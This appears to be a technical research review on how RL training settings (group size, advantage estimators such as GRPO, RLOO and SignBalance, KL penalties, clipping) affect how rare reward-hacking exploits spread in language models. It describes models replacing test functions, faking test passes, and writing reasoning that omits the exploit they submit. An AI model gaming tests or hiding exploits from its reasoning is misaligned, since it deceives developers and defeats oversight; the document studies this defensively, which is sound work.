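If independent rollouts each succeed with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ rollouts on average (*From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, 2026). The number of training steps this takes depends on the total number of rollouts per step, regardless of how they are grouped. The advantage of a lone success depends only on the size of its group, $G$, and equals $\sqrt{G-1}$. *sGPO* (2026) recommends groups of about $1/p$ rollouts for efficiency, because a group of that size is most likely to contain exactly one success, which then gets the largest possible advantage. If that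 success is an exploit, this choice of group size amplifies it.

The next table shows both effects for an exploit that makes up 0.09 percent of rollouts, with 16 prompts per step and no other passing rollouts. The last two columns give the average push from the growth model, relative to its value for groups of 16.

| Rollouts per prompt | Rollouts per step | Chance of an exploit in a step | Lone success, normalized | Relative push, normalized | Relative push, mean-centering only |
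|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 11% | 2.65 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 256 | 21% | 3.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 512 | 37% | 5.57 | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 60% | 7.94 | 2.05 | 1.05 |

At this rate, going from 16 to 64 rollouts shortens the average wait for the first exploit from about four steps to one, which saves three of the 80 to 100 steps that the LeetCode takeover needed. With normalization, the larger advantage matters more, because it doubles the push toward the exploit while the exploit is rare. That would roughly halve the time to onset at a fixed step size. With mean-centering only, the push would barely change. The shorter wait matters more for an exploit that starts at one in a million, where the average falls from about 3,900 steps to about 980.

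If the model also solves the task honestly in a fifth of its attempts, each success gets an advantage of about 2, regardless of group size. A larger batch also makes the gradient less noisy, which may let Adam move the model further in a consistent direction. This effect isn't specific to exploits.

None of these hacking experiments separates the effect of discovery from the effect of the larger advantage. Deng and colleagues kept 16 prompts per step, so quadrupling the group size also quadrupled the batch, from 256 to 1,024 rollouts. The robotics paper *Prism-GRPO* (2026) avoids this by fixing the total at 512 rollouts per update while comparing groups of 8, 16 and 32, but it measures how well robots perform their tasks, not how exploits spread.

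Larger groups do not always favor rare behavior, at least in mathematics. *F-GRPO* (2026) compares groups of 2, 8 and 32 rollouts by tracking correct solutions that the starting model rarely produced. Training reduced the probability of those solutions most with groups of 8, less with 32 and least with 2. This may be because a group of 2 seldom has mixed rewards, so training changes little, while a group of 8 often contains common correct solutions to reinforce but misses the rare ones. An exploit competing with honest solutions could follow the same pattern.

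A direct test would train the same model in three settings: 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each. The first two settings have the same group size but different numbers of rollouts per step, while the last two both use 1,024 rollouts per step in groups of different sizes. The second setting would go through the training problems four times as fast as the others, so the comparison would still need to correct for repeated problems. Onset varies so much between seeds that each setting would also need at least ten runs, the number Deng and colleagues used.

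## Other advantage estimators compared

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87. Other estimators subtract a different baseline, divide by a different number or don't divide at all. Depending on the estimator and the rest of the batch, the same exploit can get an advantage from about 1 to about 16.

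### The formulas

Let $r_i$ be the reward of rollout $i$ and $\bar r$ the mean reward of its group. The simplest estimator only centers the rewards:

$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced this version under the name Dr. GRPO, which also stops dividing each rollout's loss by its length.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each reward with the mean of the other rewards in the group:

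$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

As the right-hand side shows, RLOO multiplies the mean-centered advantage by a constant, which is 16/15 for a group of 16. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, therefore says to expect only a modest difference in practice.

Batch-wide normalization ignores which prompt a rollout belongs to. It uses the mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$ of all the rewards in the batch:

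$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

The basic form of REINFORCE++ works this way. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it also adds a KL penalty to the reward and computes the statistics over tokens, so longer rollouts count for more. Another version subtracts the group mean first and then divides by the standard deviation of the centered rewards across the batch:

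$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}_B(r-\bar r)}$$

SignBalance, from Wang and colleagues, gives every success the same advantage $c$. In a group with $n_+$ successes and $n_-$ failures, the failures share an equal and opposite total:

$$A_+=c,\qquad A_-=-c\,\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

PPO computes a separate advantage for each token. Let $V_t$ be the reward that the critic predicts after $t$ tokens, with $V_0$ the prediction from the prompt alone and $V_T$ replaced by the actual reward $R$ at the end. Without discounting, the advantage of token $t$ is

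$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,(V_{t+l}-V_{t+l-1})$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a token gets credit only for the change it causes in predicted reward. At 1, the sum reduces to $R-V_{t-1}$, the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before the token.

### The same batch under each estimator

The example below uses a batch of 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each and rewards of 0 or 1. In one group the only success is an exploit, eight groups are half right, five are all wrong and two are all right. That makes 97 successes in 256 rollouts, with a batch mean of 0.379 and a standard deviation of 0.485. The calculations are illustrative and leave out KL penalties, treat all rollouts as equally long and set $c$ to 1.

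| Estimator | Lone exploit | Success in a balanced group | Ratio | Exploit when it is the batch's only success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.87 | 1.00 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Mean-centering only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| RLOO | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| Group mean, batch deviation | 2.61 | 1.39 | 1.88 | 15.49 |
| Batch-wide | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 15.97 |
| SignBalance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

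For the fourth row, the squared centered rewards sum to 0.94 in the exploit's group, 4 in each balanced group and 0 in the uniform groups, for a total of 32.94. Dividing by 256 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.359. The exploit's centered reward of 0.9375 divided by 0.359 is 2.61. Software that divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards instead would produce 1.93 and 1.03, which have the same ratio.

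The ratio matters more than the size of the numbers, because the learning rate or Adam can absorb a factor that applies to every rollout. By that ratio, GRPO favors the exploit about twice as much as the estimators that subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's own standard deviation.

The comparison looks similar for whole groups. If each mixed group is weighted by the strength of its update, the exploit's group supplies 5.7 percent of the total under GRPO, 2.8 percent under mean-centering and 1.5 percent under SignBalance.

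PPO has no row because its advantages depend on the critic. If the critic's prediction from the prompt equals the group's pass rate and $\lambda$ is 1, the first token gets the same advantage as with mean-centering, which is 0.94 for the exploit and 0.5 for a success in a balanced group.

Unlike the other estimators, batch-wide normalization assigns nonzero advantages to rollouts in uniform groups. Each rollout in the five all-wrong groups gets −0.78, and each rollout in the two all-right groups gets 1.28. If the two all-right groups consisted entirely of exploits, GRPO would give them zero advantage, while batch-wide normalization would reinforce the particular texts the model had sampled.

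Over many batches, though, batch-wide normalization favors a rare exploit no less than mean-centering does. If the batch statistics stay roughly constant, the expected push on the exploit's log-odds in the two-outcome model is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma_B}$$

which is the mean-centering result for large groups divided by a number that all prompts share. In the example, 38 percent of this push comes from penalizing failures, including those in groups without an exploit. In a real language model, penalizing failures spreads probability over many other responses, so less of it may reach the exploit. *SeeUPO* (2026) identifies the general distinction: batch-level normalization applies the same constants to all samples, while group-level normalization uses a factor that changes from prompt to prompt.

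### When the exploit is the batch's only success

Suppose every other rollout in the batch fails. Under batch-wide normalization, a success in a batch of 256 with $m$ successes gets

$$\sqrt{\frac{256-m}{m}}$$

With $m=1$ this is about 16, four times what GRPO gives the same exploit. The two estimators give a lone exploit equal weight when the batch has 16 successes, a pass rate of 6.25 percent. Below that rate, batch-wide normalization gives it more weight. Subtracting the group mean first only lowers the $m=1$ value to 15.5.

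Such batches are unlikely when a model solves a fifth of the problems, as Qwen3-4B did in the LeetCode environment. They are more likely on tasks far beyond the model's ability, where an exploit may be the only way to pass.

The advantage of 16 doesn't necessarily move the model four times as far. The exploit is the only success in that batch, so the main difference from GRPO is the size of the gradient, and gradient-norm clipping may remove that difference. Adam removes only part of it, because its running averages still reflect earlier, smaller gradients.

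Mean-centering, RLOO and SignBalance have no such spike, but under mean-centering and RLOO the advantage depends on the size of the reward. With the LeetCode rewards, where passing adds 3 points, mean-centering gives the lone exploit an advantage of 2.81 and a success in a balanced group 1.5. Lowering the reward for passing reduces both advantages, but has no effect under GRPO.

### Dynamic sampling

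DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also changes which groups are used in the update. Its dynamic sampling generates responses to more prompts than the batch needs, discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and continues until the batch contains only mixed groups. In the example, it would replace seven groups with mixed ones.

The lone exploit's advantage under GRPO stays at 3.87 because its own group hasn't changed. But if one in nine of the replacement groups also has a lone exploit, the expected number of such groups per update rises from 1 to about 1.8.

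Dynamic sampling rules out the extreme case for batch-wide normalization. Because each group of 16 then has at least one success, the batch pass rate can't fall below 6.25 percent, and a success can't receive an advantage above 3.87. The same limit applies when the estimator subtracts the group mean and divides by the batch standard deviation.

This protection requires generating many groups when almost nothing passes. If the only successes are exploits at a rate of 0.09 percent, about 1.4 percent of groups are mixed, so filling a batch with 16 mixed groups requires generating roughly 1,100. Training software usually stops well before that. Yu, for example, allowed at most ten generation batches per update.

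Yu also shows that training results can depend heavily on how a uniform group is defined. With the GSM8K reward that penalized length, Yu ran DAPO's standard trainer twice, changing only the score that the filter used to identify uniform groups. When the filter used correctness, 29 of 40 steps needed a second generation batch, and accuracy rose from 0.714 to 0.763. When it used the reward including the length penalty, no step needed a second batch, because wrong answers of different lengths received different rewards and so their group did not count as uniform. Accuracy fell from 0.716 to 0.160. Each result comes from a single run.

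A filter based on correctness solves Yu's problem because the verifier there correctly identifies wrong answers. The filter can't remove a lone exploit, because the verifier marks the exploit as correct and the group therefore counts as mixed.

### What a critic could add

GRPO assigns one advantage to each response, which *SPPO* (2026) describes as treating the whole response as a single action. A critic can distinguish between parts of a response, so in principle it could identify where an exploit begins.

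Suppose a LeetCode response contains an incorrect solution followed by a replacement test function, and the critic predicts a reward of 0.05 throughout the solution and 0.95 once the replacement is complete. With $\lambda=0$, the tokens of the incorrect solution get almost no advantage, and the advantages of the replacement's tokens add up to 0.90. With $\lambda=1$, the tokens of the incorrect solution each get an advantage of 0.95, because the critic's later predictions don't affect their advantages.

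More precise credit assignment doesn't discourage the exploit, because the critic learns to predict the verifier's reward. It therefore assigns value to replacing the test function, and training reinforces the specific tokens that do so.

A critic could help when a response solves the problem correctly but also tampers with the tests. If the critic accurately predicts that the solution will pass, the predicted reward might already be 0.9 before the tampering starts. The lines that replace the test function can then earn an advantage of only about 0.1, whereas GRPO gives them the same advantage as the solution. This would weaken one of the ways GRPO can reinforce tampering. But the critic would have to predict whether a program works before the tests run, which is hard on the same problems where exploits work best.

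It also requires a critic that has learned to recognize the exploit. The critic would be least informative while the exploit is still rare, since at its starting rate the LeetCode model would supply only about 18 examples in 80 steps. A critic that had not yet learned to recognize the exploit would keep predicting 0.05 until the reward arrived. With $\lambda=0$, only the final token would then get any credit. With $\lambda=1$, every token would get 0.95, which is close to mean-centering.

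Even an accurate critic may not change the direction of training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, for large groups, GRPO's expected gradient on a prompt points in the same direction as that of an actor-critic method such as PPO. GRPO doesn't measure each token's contribution, but averaging over many rollouts recovers the credit a critic would assign. The two gradients differ only by a per-prompt scale factor, which comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. A critic can therefore reduce the noise in each update, but it does not inherently favor honest solutions.

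### SignBalance's scores

Wang and colleagues designed SignBalance to address lucky guesses, which, like exploits, pass the verifier without the model doing the work. A model that can't solve a multiple-choice question still sometimes guesses the right answer, and GRPO gives a rare lucky pass a large advantage. Open-ended mathematics has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Of the about 7,500 problems in Wang and colleagues' training set, 56 percent have answers from a small set, such as small integers, and always answering "2" would score 2.69 percent.

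The estimator was built in steps. Normalizing successes and failures separately still left the advantages dependent on how many of each there were. Using only the sign of the reward removed this dependence, but the total positive and negative advantages no longer matched. Rescaling the failures restored the balance and, in the smaller model, raised the average score from 35.09 to 36.61.

| Average over eight math benchmarks | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Base |
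|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.02 | 38.90 |
| PPO | 34.04 | 41.59 |
| REINFORCE++ | 34.22 | 42.30 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 42.51 |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 42.80 |
| RLOO | 34.75 | 43.05 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 42.60 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 43.78 |

SignBalance beat GRPO by 2.37 points with the smaller model and 0.98 with the larger one, though the two models were tested on different sets of benchmarks. With the smaller model, it beat DAPO by only 0.34 points, and it scored 3 points below GRPO on MATH-500, a standard set of open-ended problems.

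Some of the larger gains amount to only a few more correct answers. The increase from 6.02 to 10.84 percent on the AMC competition problems matches a change from 5 to 9 correct answers out of 83. The scores also come from each method's best checkpoint, although Wang and colleagues report that SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO throughout training. These results don't measure hacking, but they show that giving a lone success less weight need not reduce accuracy, at least in these two models.

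Although SignBalance reduces the weight of the first exploit, it could make an exploit harder to displace once it dominates. In a group with 15 successes and one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. If the successes are exploits and the failure is an honest attempt, SignBalance penalizes the honest attempt almost four times as heavily as GRPO does.

### The case for dividing by the standard deviation

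In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way of choosing the step size. An optimizer can safely take larger steps where curvature is low, meaning that the gradient changes slowly as the parameters move. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate $p$ is at most proportional to the reward variance, $p(1-p)$. Prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always passes therefore have lower curvature, and dividing by the standard deviation gives them larger steps.

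In theory, normalization gives a better guarantee on training speed when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified model, one correct answer per problem, and no interference between the gradients of different problems. In practice, the last assumption held approximately at the start of training but less well later.

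Their experiments support the defense in some settings. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, all methods performed similarly for the first 100 steps. By step 300, group normalization was ahead of mean-centering by about 3 percentage points on an easy training set and 7 on a hard one. The gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that had already solved most of its training problems, there was no clear difference between group normalization, batch normalization and mean-centering across three seeds.

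The proof is about how fast the reward rises, and it assumes a single correct answer, which excludes exploits. If the model can pass only by cheating, the same reasoning justifies a larger step toward cheating. Wang also argues that the defense fails when a small extra reward accounts for most of the variation within a group, as it did for the household agents in ALFWorld.

Other accuracy comparisons disagree about whether the choice matters:

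- *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, found no significant difference between normalizing within groups, normalizing within minibatches and not normalizing. The developers chose minibatches.
- *Part I* (2025), a broad test of common training techniques, found that the group mean with the batch standard deviation clearly outperformed full group normalization.
- *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) reports nearly identical scores with and without group normalization in most of its control tasks.

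Removing the division can also keep a model from learning uncommon behaviors that the developer wants, because the division amplifies those as well as reward hacks. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Before training, the model used the correct format in 4.7 percent of responses. GRPO raised this to 76.3 percent, while GRPO without the division ended at 0 percent, averaged over five runs.

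GRPO can also favor partial success. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), early learning sped up much more under GRPO than under RLOO when programs were rewarded for the share of tests they passed. The suggested reason is that GRPO amplifies partial passes when complete ones are scarce. The early gain didn't last under either estimator.

### Hack rates under different estimators

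Few experiments compare hack rates while changing only the estimator. The ranking in the shared batch is therefore based mainly on arithmetic, and the evidence for choosing one estimator over another comes mainly from accuracy benchmarks.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, come closest to a direct test. They trained two models on mathematics with a deliberately flawed reward that gave half its points for a correct answer and half for any negative number. Only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative answer. Every run used the same starting model, training data and amount of training. The comparison includes MO-GRPO, which normalizes each of the two rewards within the group before adding them.

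| Training | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model | Solved within four attempts, 1.7B | Solved within four attempts, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.5% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness reward only | 3.6% | 3.9% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| GRPO | 99.9% | 100% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 100% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 99.9% | 100% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

Negative answers started below 1 percent and became dominant with all three estimators, so removing the division doesn't prevent a rare exploit from taking over. Prime Intellect's results with rewarded words also support this, if those runs used the trainer's default of mean-centering. But because every run ended near 100 percent, the final rates don't show whether the exploit spread more slowly with one estimator.

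The formulas also predict a difference that doesn't show up with equal weights. If the flaw is worth only 0.1 points and one of 16 wrong answers is a negative number, GRPO still gives that answer an advantage of 3.87, while mean-centering gives it 0.094. At this weight, GRPO led to 99.9 percent negative answers in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 4.1 percent in the larger one. The main comparison tests Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so it leaves out the setting where removing the division should matter most.

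Yu's runs with the length penalty test a small extra reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell to zero under GRPO and reached 0.675 under Dr. GRPO. The difference, based on one run per method, supports the arithmetic for small rewards, but the runs didn't measure exploits.

One comparison appears to reverse the ranking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. The reward was 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, 1 for similar wording and −1 for nearly everything else, regardless of the question. A judge model classified 48 to 53 percent of responses as hacking after GRPO and 67 to 68 percent after RLOO.

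The scale of the reward may explain this. In a group of eight, the first response to use the exact phrase gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO if the others all score −1. When half the group succeeds, each success gets 1 under GRPO and 3.43 under RLOO. The ratio of the rare response's advantage to a common success's is higher under GRPO, but both advantages are smaller. Yao and colleagues likewise suggest that normalization dilutes extreme rewards and slows training. They included the KL penalty in the reward for RLOO, so the estimator wasn't the only difference.

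In their DAPO runs, the hacking rate ranged from 67.2 percent for the model with 2 billion parameters to 45.5 percent for the one with 8 billion. They describe the DAPO setting as a change to the loss and clip range, so these figures are weak evidence of how dynamic sampling affects hacking.

Other evidence is indirect. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model learned to exploit the same loophole under both RLOO and GRPO, but the comparison was meant to test a method for detecting hacking, not to measure when it began. *GARDO* (2025) found that removing the standard deviation reduced reward hacking in image-generating diffusion models but did not eliminate it.

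Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, measured the effect of standard-deviation normalization on Countdown-Code, a coding-style task, but only with a stronger verifier checking some of the accepted rollouts. They started from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its responses and penalized the cheats they caught, with larger penalties to make up for those they missed. The hack rate over the last ten steps averaged 19.06 percent with normalization and 0.82 percent without it.

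The formula shows why the division weakened the penalty. In a group with four exploits and four failures, catching one exploit lowers its reward to −5.94. Normalization limits the caught exploit's advantage to −2.42, while the three uncaught exploits still get 0.59 each. This comparison used only one run with the division and one without it. Another way of choosing which rollouts to check worked well in both cases.

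## KL penalties, clipping and entropy as brakes or accelerants

Removing the division by the standard deviation did not stop rare exploits from taking over, but other training settings might. KL penalties and clipping limit how far training moves the model, while entropy bonuses and sampling temperature change how often it produces unusual outputs. Developers choose these settings mostly to keep training stable, and none of them distinguishes an exploit from a genuine solution.

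### How large a KL penalty would have to be

For one prompt, the penalized objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o)-\beta\sum_o \pi(o)\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. The quantity $r(o)-\beta\log[\pi(o)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)]$ must therefore be the same for every response. If an exploit earns $\Delta$ more reward than a failure, it follows that

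$$\frac{\pi(\text{exploit})}{\pi(\text{failure})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{exploit})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{failure})}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The thresholds below are illustrative arithmetic from this formula, not published results. Suppose the exploit starts at 0.09 percent and everything else fails. The reference odds are about 1 to 1,110, and the logarithm of 1,110 is 7.01. With a reward gap of 1, the exploit stays under half only if β exceeds 1/7.01, or about 0.14. A model that switches entirely to the exploit gains 1 in reward and incurs a penalty of 7.01β, which is only 0.14 when β is 0.02.

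Standard-deviation normalization raises the threshold for β. In the large-group approximation, the gap between the advantages of a success and a failure is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which equals 2 when the exploit reaches half of all rollouts. Keeping the exploit below half therefore requires a β of about 0.29, regardless of the size of the reward. With mean-centering only, the threshold grows with the reward, so the 3 points for passing in the LeetCode environment would raise the threshold from 0.14 to 0.43.

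The 0.29 also assumes that training approaches the optimum in small steps. When the exploit is at 0.09 percent, the normalized gap is about 33, so Mroueh's idealized iteration, which fully maximizes the objective before sampling again, would overshoot immediately. A penalty that can contain a rare exploit may also not contain a common one. With small steps and a β of 0.3, an exploit that started at 0.09 percent would grow to about 43 percent and stop there. If it started above about 81 percent, it would keep growing, because normalization gives the few remaining failures very negative advantages.

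The KL coefficients in actual hacking runs are far smaller. Wong and colleagues used 0.001, Deng and colleagues used 0.001 by default and up to 0.01 in sweeps, and Moya and colleagues used no penalty. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) went up to 0.02 in its main runs. At 0.02 with a reward gap of 1, the formula multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{50}$, so almost all of the optimal policy's outputs are exploits.

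Replacing the reference model during training weakens the penalty further. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if training reaches the optimum before each replacement, the result after $i$ rounds is the same as with a single fixed reference and a penalty of β/i. With a β of 0.2 and a reward gap of 1, the first round raises the exploit rate from 0.09 percent to about 12 percent. If the developer then makes that model the reference, the second round raises the rate to 95 percent.

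The same formula implies that a strong penalty also suppresses genuine solutions. Exploits and genuine solutions earn the same reward, so on any one prompt the optimum keeps them in the same proportion as in the reference model. When the reference model solves a problem honestly in 20 percent of attempts and cheats in 0.09 percent, exploits remain a tiny minority of accepted rollouts at any β. When genuine solutions are as rare as exploits, the penalty holds both back equally. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that regularization can't guarantee a reduction in exploits alone.

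When rewards are pass or fail, a large enough KL coefficient β can suppress a hack, because the verifier can overrate a response by at most one pass. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that such a β may not exist for learned reward models. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not vanishingly rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model.

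### The penalty in GRPO's usual form

The thresholds assume that training follows the exact gradient of the KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that widely used software libraries contain gradient estimators that do not optimize the intended penalty. GRPO's own formula has this problem if the software simply differentiates the penalty term on sampled tokens. The gradient of the term $D_{i,t}$ is

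$$\nabla_\theta D_{i,t}=\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

where both probabilities are those of the sampled token. If training has made the token ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the factor in parentheses is 0.9. At a hundred times it is 0.99, and it never exceeds 1. The exact gradient uses the logarithm of the ratio instead, which is 2.3 at ten times and 4.6 at a hundred, so its resistance keeps growing. With a β of 0.02, GRPO's usual penalty subtracts at most 0.02 from the weight on an exploit's token, while a lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87.

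Averaged over samples from the current model, this is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The table shows the rate at which an exploit that starts at 0.09 percent would settle in the two-outcome model with large groups. These values are also illustrative calculations.

| β | Exact penalty, mean-centering | Exact penalty, normalized | GRPO's usual penalty, mean-centering | GRPO's usual penalty, normalized |
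|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 95% | over 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 43% | 70% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 6% | 3% | 50% |

Under the usual KL penalty, holding the exploit rate at one half requires a coefficient β of about 0.5 with mean-centering, or about 1 with normalization. The exploit's starting rate hardly affects these thresholds. Coefficients that large would also limit nearly everything else the model could learn.

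### UK AISI's runs with three coefficients

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, UK AISI compared several KL coefficients in hackable environments. It trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks came from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, filtered to those hard enough that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them. Each environment allowed three exploits. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that rewrites the test report to "passed".

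In the main comparison, the system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. The researchers trained four models using DAPO, each at β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to hack at most of these values. One run with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then lost the behavior. The researchers also saw several long runs in which reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly. They have no explanation for this, so the lost behavior is weak evidence for any braking effect.

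A further sweep with the larger Olmo model extended β to 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the exploits. Lower coefficients led to faster hacking, so the penalty did slow the exploit somewhat. But the values in the main comparison rarely prevented it, as expected from the arithmetic. The prompts probably made prevention harder. If a description of the exploits raised the starting rate to 5 percent, for example, the exact β threshold for a reward gap of 1 would rise from 0.14 to 0.34.

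### A penalty that worked below the threshold

Contrary to these calculations, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 eliminated hacking. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B in the LeetCode environment, with a system prompt that cast the model as a programmer.

| Evaluated with the training prompt | Exploits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
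| Before training | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the default persona | 0.2% | 44.2% |

The threshold describes where training would end up, but a run can stop long before that. The penalty barely resists an exploit while it is rare, so a slower climb toward the same optimum isn't a satisfying explanation. With the exact KL penalty at a coefficient of 0.05, if an exploit had grown tenfold from 0.09 to 0.9 percent, the penalty would offset about 11 percent of the push toward it under mean-centering and about 3 percent under normalization in groups of 16.

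The penalty may instead have worked through the rest of the response. It applies to every token of every rollout, including rollouts in uniform groups, where the reward contributes no gradient. With Adam, these extra gradients can reduce the reward's share of each step. They could also prevent more general changes, such as writing test functions more often, that make the exploit easier to find by chance. This is a guess, but it fits the small gain in accuracy, which suggests that the penalty held back useful learning along with the exploit.

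The last row of the table uses a different penalty. The model trains with the programmer prompt, but the penalty compares the trained and original models on responses that the trained model writes with no system prompt. In the paper's terms, this preserves the model's default persona. With the same weight of 0.05, this penalty suppressed exploits while keeping most of the accuracy gain. The difference in hack rates is clear, but the difference in accuracy is less certain, because accuracy varied between runs by 6.3 points with ordinary GRPO and by 3.8 with the new method.

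*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty that seems even less able to affect an exploit, because it compares the two models' predictions only on prompt tokens and leaves the response unconstrained. Across three reward-hacking tasks, it still kept hack rates under 3 percent, where ordinary training reached up to 100 percent, and accuracy was at least as high. Swapping prompt-token activations between models could also transfer hacking or reduce it.

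Neither penalty applies directly to exploits produced during training, so a formula that treats each response as a separate choice would predict little effect from either. Their success suggests that an exploit spreads partly through changes in how the model represents the task, and that blocking those changes can keep it from becoming common. The choice of text used to measure the divergence may matter more than the size of β. Both methods are new, and whether they work in longer runs or against exploits that a model already uses often is still unknown.

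### Reasoning that leaves out the exploit

A KL penalty can also hide an exploit without preventing it. UK AISI first noticed this when it compared two Olmo runs. Both models learned to hack, but the one trained with a β of 0.02 often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submitted an exploit. In a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation* (2026), UK AISI repeated the comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with three random seeds and found the same difference each time. UK AISI called reasoning unfaithful when it didn't match the output, for example when the model cheated without mentioning it.

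Applying the odds formula to the reasoning alone gives one possible explanation. If the model can write the exploit equally well without reasoning about it first, mentioning the exploit in the reasoning earns no extra reward. $\Delta$ is then zero, and the odds of mentioning it return to their reference value at the optimum. The exploit still earns the full reward, so it survives. UK AISI favors a similar account, in which the penalty suppresses the tokens that describe the hack. It also tested three other models on known exploits without letting them reason, and they could almost always produce the exploit.

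Two changes to training support this account. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the submitted code, not the reasoning, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. When they instead awarded 4 points for passing the tests and deducted 0.5 for unfaithful reasoning, the reasoning became almost fully faithful. That deduction relied on a language-model judge, and UK AISI is unsure whether training against such a judge has side effects.

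The KL penalty doesn't account for all of the unfaithfulness. In one run of Qwen2.5-32B without the penalty, about 70 percent of the reasoning was still unfaithful, compared with nearly 100 percent with it. All of these runs used the same three simple exploits on every problem, so a model could memorize them. A more complicated exploit might require reasoning, and then rewarding the exploit would also reward the text that describes it.

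The effect is large for a penalty that, at a β of 0.02, contributed roughly 2 to 3 percent of the total loss. A developer who adds a weak penalty to keep the reasoning readable may therefore get little protection from exploits and also make them harder to find by reading the reasoning. However, models with faithful reasoning showed misaligned behavior about three times as often on separate tests, so models with unfaithful reasoning may have learned the exploit more narrowly.

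Leaving out the KL penalty doesn't by itself make a run unstable. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run of OLMo-2-7B with a β of 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million rollouts while the divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated. The lecture calls this pattern healthy. Divergence would also be a poor way to detect exploits. An exploit that grows from 0.09 percent to half of all responses adds only about 2.8 to the divergence per response, while an average drift of 0.01 per token over a 500-token response adds 5.

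### How much clipping slows a rare token

The clip range limits relative changes in a token's probability, so it restricts rare tokens most in absolute terms. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token sampled at 0.1 percent probability can rise to 0.12 percent before it stops contributing to the gradient for that batch. A token sampled at more than about 83 percent can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100 percent.

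Suppose an exploit depends on one unlikely token, and each batch raises its probability exactly to the limit. The number of batches needed to go from 0.1 to 50 percent is

$$\frac{\log(0.5/0.001)}{\log 1.2}\approx 34$$

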